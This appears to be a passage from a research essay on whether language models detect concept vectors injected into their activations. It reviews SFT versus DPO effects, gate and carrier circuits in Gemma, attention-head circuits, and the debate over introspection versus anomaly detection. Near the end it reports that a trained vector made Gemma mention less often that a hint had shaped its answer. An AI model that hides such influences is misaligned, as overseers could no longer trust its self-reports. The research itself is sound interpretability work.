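SFT can teach the task if the examples are about it. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes using SFT to train small models to say which of ten sentences a researcher had altered in the model's internal state. The Olmo runs support the narrower conclusion that ordinary preference pairs produce the ability as a by-product and ordinary SFT examples don't.

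### A better detector or a different default

The score combines a model's sensitivity to injections with its general tendency to say "yes". The authorship experiments showed that these two can change separately, and a change in the tendency to say "yes" could by itself turn a negative score into a positive one.

Suppose that "yes" leads "no" by one logit when there is no injection, and that an injection raises this lead by two for half of the concepts and lowers it by two for the other half. If the model always gives the answer with the higher logit, it says "yes" in every trial without an injection and in half of those with one, for a score of −50. Now suppose that training lowers the lead by two in all trials but doesn't change how the injections affect the logits. The model then says "no" in every trial without an injection and "yes" in half of those with one, for a score of +50.

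Some of the results fit this explanation. The SFT models had clearly negative scores, which would be odd if they just couldn't tell the trials apart. Training on shuffled pairs, which contained no consistent preference, raised the score by 12 of the 26 points that separate the official SFT checkpoint from standard DPO. The grading could also have contributed to the negative scores. It counts incoherent answers as "no", so an injection that garbles the text lowers the detection rate.

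Calculating an AUC from the "yes" and "no" logits at the SFT and DPO checkpoints would help show whether DPO made the model more sensitive to injections or only changed its default answer. In the example, the AUC is 0.5 both before and after training. If it rose during DPO, the model would have become more sensitive.

### How an injection changes the answer

The best evidence that DPO does more than give the model a new default comes from the internals of Gemma 3 27B. Macar and colleagues traced the path from the injection to the answer using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce an MLP's output from its input.

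An injection at layer 37 first activates many features, called evidence carriers, in the next few layers. These become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to particular concepts, such as one for geological terms that responds to granite, and others respond to many. The carriers then suppress a smaller set of features in layers 45 to 61, called gates, that push the model towards answering "no". In ordinary text, the most important gate is active just before an emphatic "no". In the experiment, it is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls whether researchers add the concept vector or subtract it.

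For example, suppose the rest of the network favours "yes" by one logit and the gates subtract four, so that "no" leads by three. An injection activates 100 carriers, each of which weakens the gates' effect by 0.035 logits. Together they weaken it by 3.5, so the gates now subtract only 0.5 and the answer changes to "yes", which leads by 0.5.

Macar and colleagues tested this account by resetting features to the values they have without an injection. Resetting up to 200 gates lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into a run without an injection made the model claim a detection up to 25.1% of the time. The carriers are much more spread out, and lowering detection from 38.6% to 13.8% required resetting 441,000 of them. Resetting the features that most directly promote "yes" had almost no effect.

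Gemma relies only partly on the gates to name the concept. When Macar and colleagues began its answer with a claim that it had detected a concept, Gemma named the right one 57.7% of the time. After they reset the gates, it still did so 46.2% of the time.

They also tested whether detection depends on a single direction, with some concept vectors pointing towards "yes". They split each vector into its component along the average difference between detected and undetected concepts, and the remainder. Replacing that component in detected concepts with one from an undetected concept lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping the remainder instead lowered it to 44.4%, so both parts matter. In another test, they injected the difference between two concepts, using A − B in some trials and B − A in others. If only one direction mattered, at most one of these could trigger a detection. Among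 pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, both differences triggered a detection in 23.3% of cases. This is also hard to explain if each vector only pushes the "yes" logit up or down, as in the example above.

In Gemma's base model, the gates responded much more weakly to injections, and intervening on any one layer's attention or MLP output had no meaningful effect on detection. This is reasonable evidence that post-training builds the circuit, but it has two weaknesses. The transcoders came from the post-trained model, so they could miss features specific to the base model. The base model also reported detecting injections equally often with and without them, so there was little detection ability for an intervention to disrupt.

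The larger gap in the evidence is that the circuit was found in Gemma, while the training runs used Olmo. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't find out how post-training produces the gates. Looking for the same gates in Olmo's SFT and DPO checkpoints would show whether DPO creates them.

Trained refusal also reduces the ability, since suppressing refusal in Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from zero to 7.3%.

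### What a base model can already report

A different task shows that post-training isn't always necessary. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave Olmo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one sentence, and asked which one had changed. The base model chose the right sentence 89.6% of the time when they added the vector at layer 0 and 37.7% of the time when they added it at layer 6. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

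The information needed for this task is easy to read from the model's activations. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a probe at the last token identified the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model itself still answered at chance. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, because untrained attention still carries traces of the disturbance to later tokens.

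Rubin and colleagues note that they didn't test the yes-or-no task that Macar and colleagues used. The two results are compatible, because choosing among nine sentences doesn't require the model to decide whether anything has happened. A model that always says "yes" can still pick the right sentence. Olmo's base model therefore seems to have at least some of the information that detection needs. DPO may mainly make that information usable for a yes-or-no answer, much as SFT did for negated statements. The instruction data in Olmo's midtraining could also have helped the base model choose the right sentence.

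### A circuit of attention heads

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues found a similar division of labour in different components. They gave three instruction-trained models with 4 to 12 billion parameters a list of ten words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to answer with the position or "none", and the researchers read the answer from the logits of its first token, so they didn't need a language model to judge it. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, the models identified the correct position in about 44% to 66% of trials with an injection. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without one.

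A set of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, called "gate heads", influenced whether the model reported a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named. Resetting the gate heads to their values without an injection raised the share of "none" answers from 24–38% to 61–82%. When Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position about 38–40% of the time and the gate heads' position 3–5% of the time.

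Both studies found that models separate the decision to report something from the content of the report, but they disagree about which components are involved. Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered and traced detection mainly to MLPs. The difference between the two studies' tasks could explain this. Zou and colleagues disturbed one word early in the prompt, so attention had to carry the information to the last token. In the original task, the injection usually continues until the model answers, so the disturbance is already present at the last token. Zou and colleagues didn't examine base, SFT or DPO checkpoints, so we can't tell from the attention heads they identified which stage of training creates the ability.

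### Introspection or anomaly detection

Researchers disagree about whether any of this is introspection. Lindsey counts a model's report as introspection only if it is accurate, depends causally on the internal state, and is not something the model could infer from its earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, rather than merely translate the state into words. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

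Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models may only detect that something is unusual. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the original task, often reported these as injections. When the researchers also offered "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer, Llama mostly chose an injection and Qwen mostly chose no intervention. This is good evidence that the reports aren't specific to injections. It doesn't refute the circuit finding, since Macar and colleagues describe the circuit as detecting anomalies.

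*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reached a related conclusion with two very large models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. If detecting an injection gave the model access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should be closer to that concept.

Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that an injection can easily produce a false "yes". At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. At the better settings, Qwen reported injections more often than it made any of these false claims, so they conclude that some real detection remains. They observed no false positives in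 30 trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama, but with so few trials the true rates could still be several per cent.

Sensitivity to random disturbances depends on the model and the task. Zou and colleagues argue against a general anomaly detector because, when they injected random directions of the same size as the concept vectors, their models almost never found the right position and reported an injection no more often than when there was none. But they had chosen the layer, the strength and the 300 concepts because these worked well, and they made no such selection for the random directions. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, half the injections were random directions, and Olmo's base model must have located at least 79% of them to reach its overall score.

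Success on this task also does not make a model's other statements about itself more trustworthy. Macar and colleagues trained a single constant vector that raised Gemma's detection rate on new concepts by about 75 percentage points without adding false positives. With the same vector, Gemma recognised 16.1% of the text that researchers had written into its answers, down from 36.3%, and less often mentioned that a hint had influenced its answer. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injected "pain" states that changed models' behaviour and that a probe could detect at the point where the answer forms. The models reported these states no more often than in matched controls, with one exception, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.
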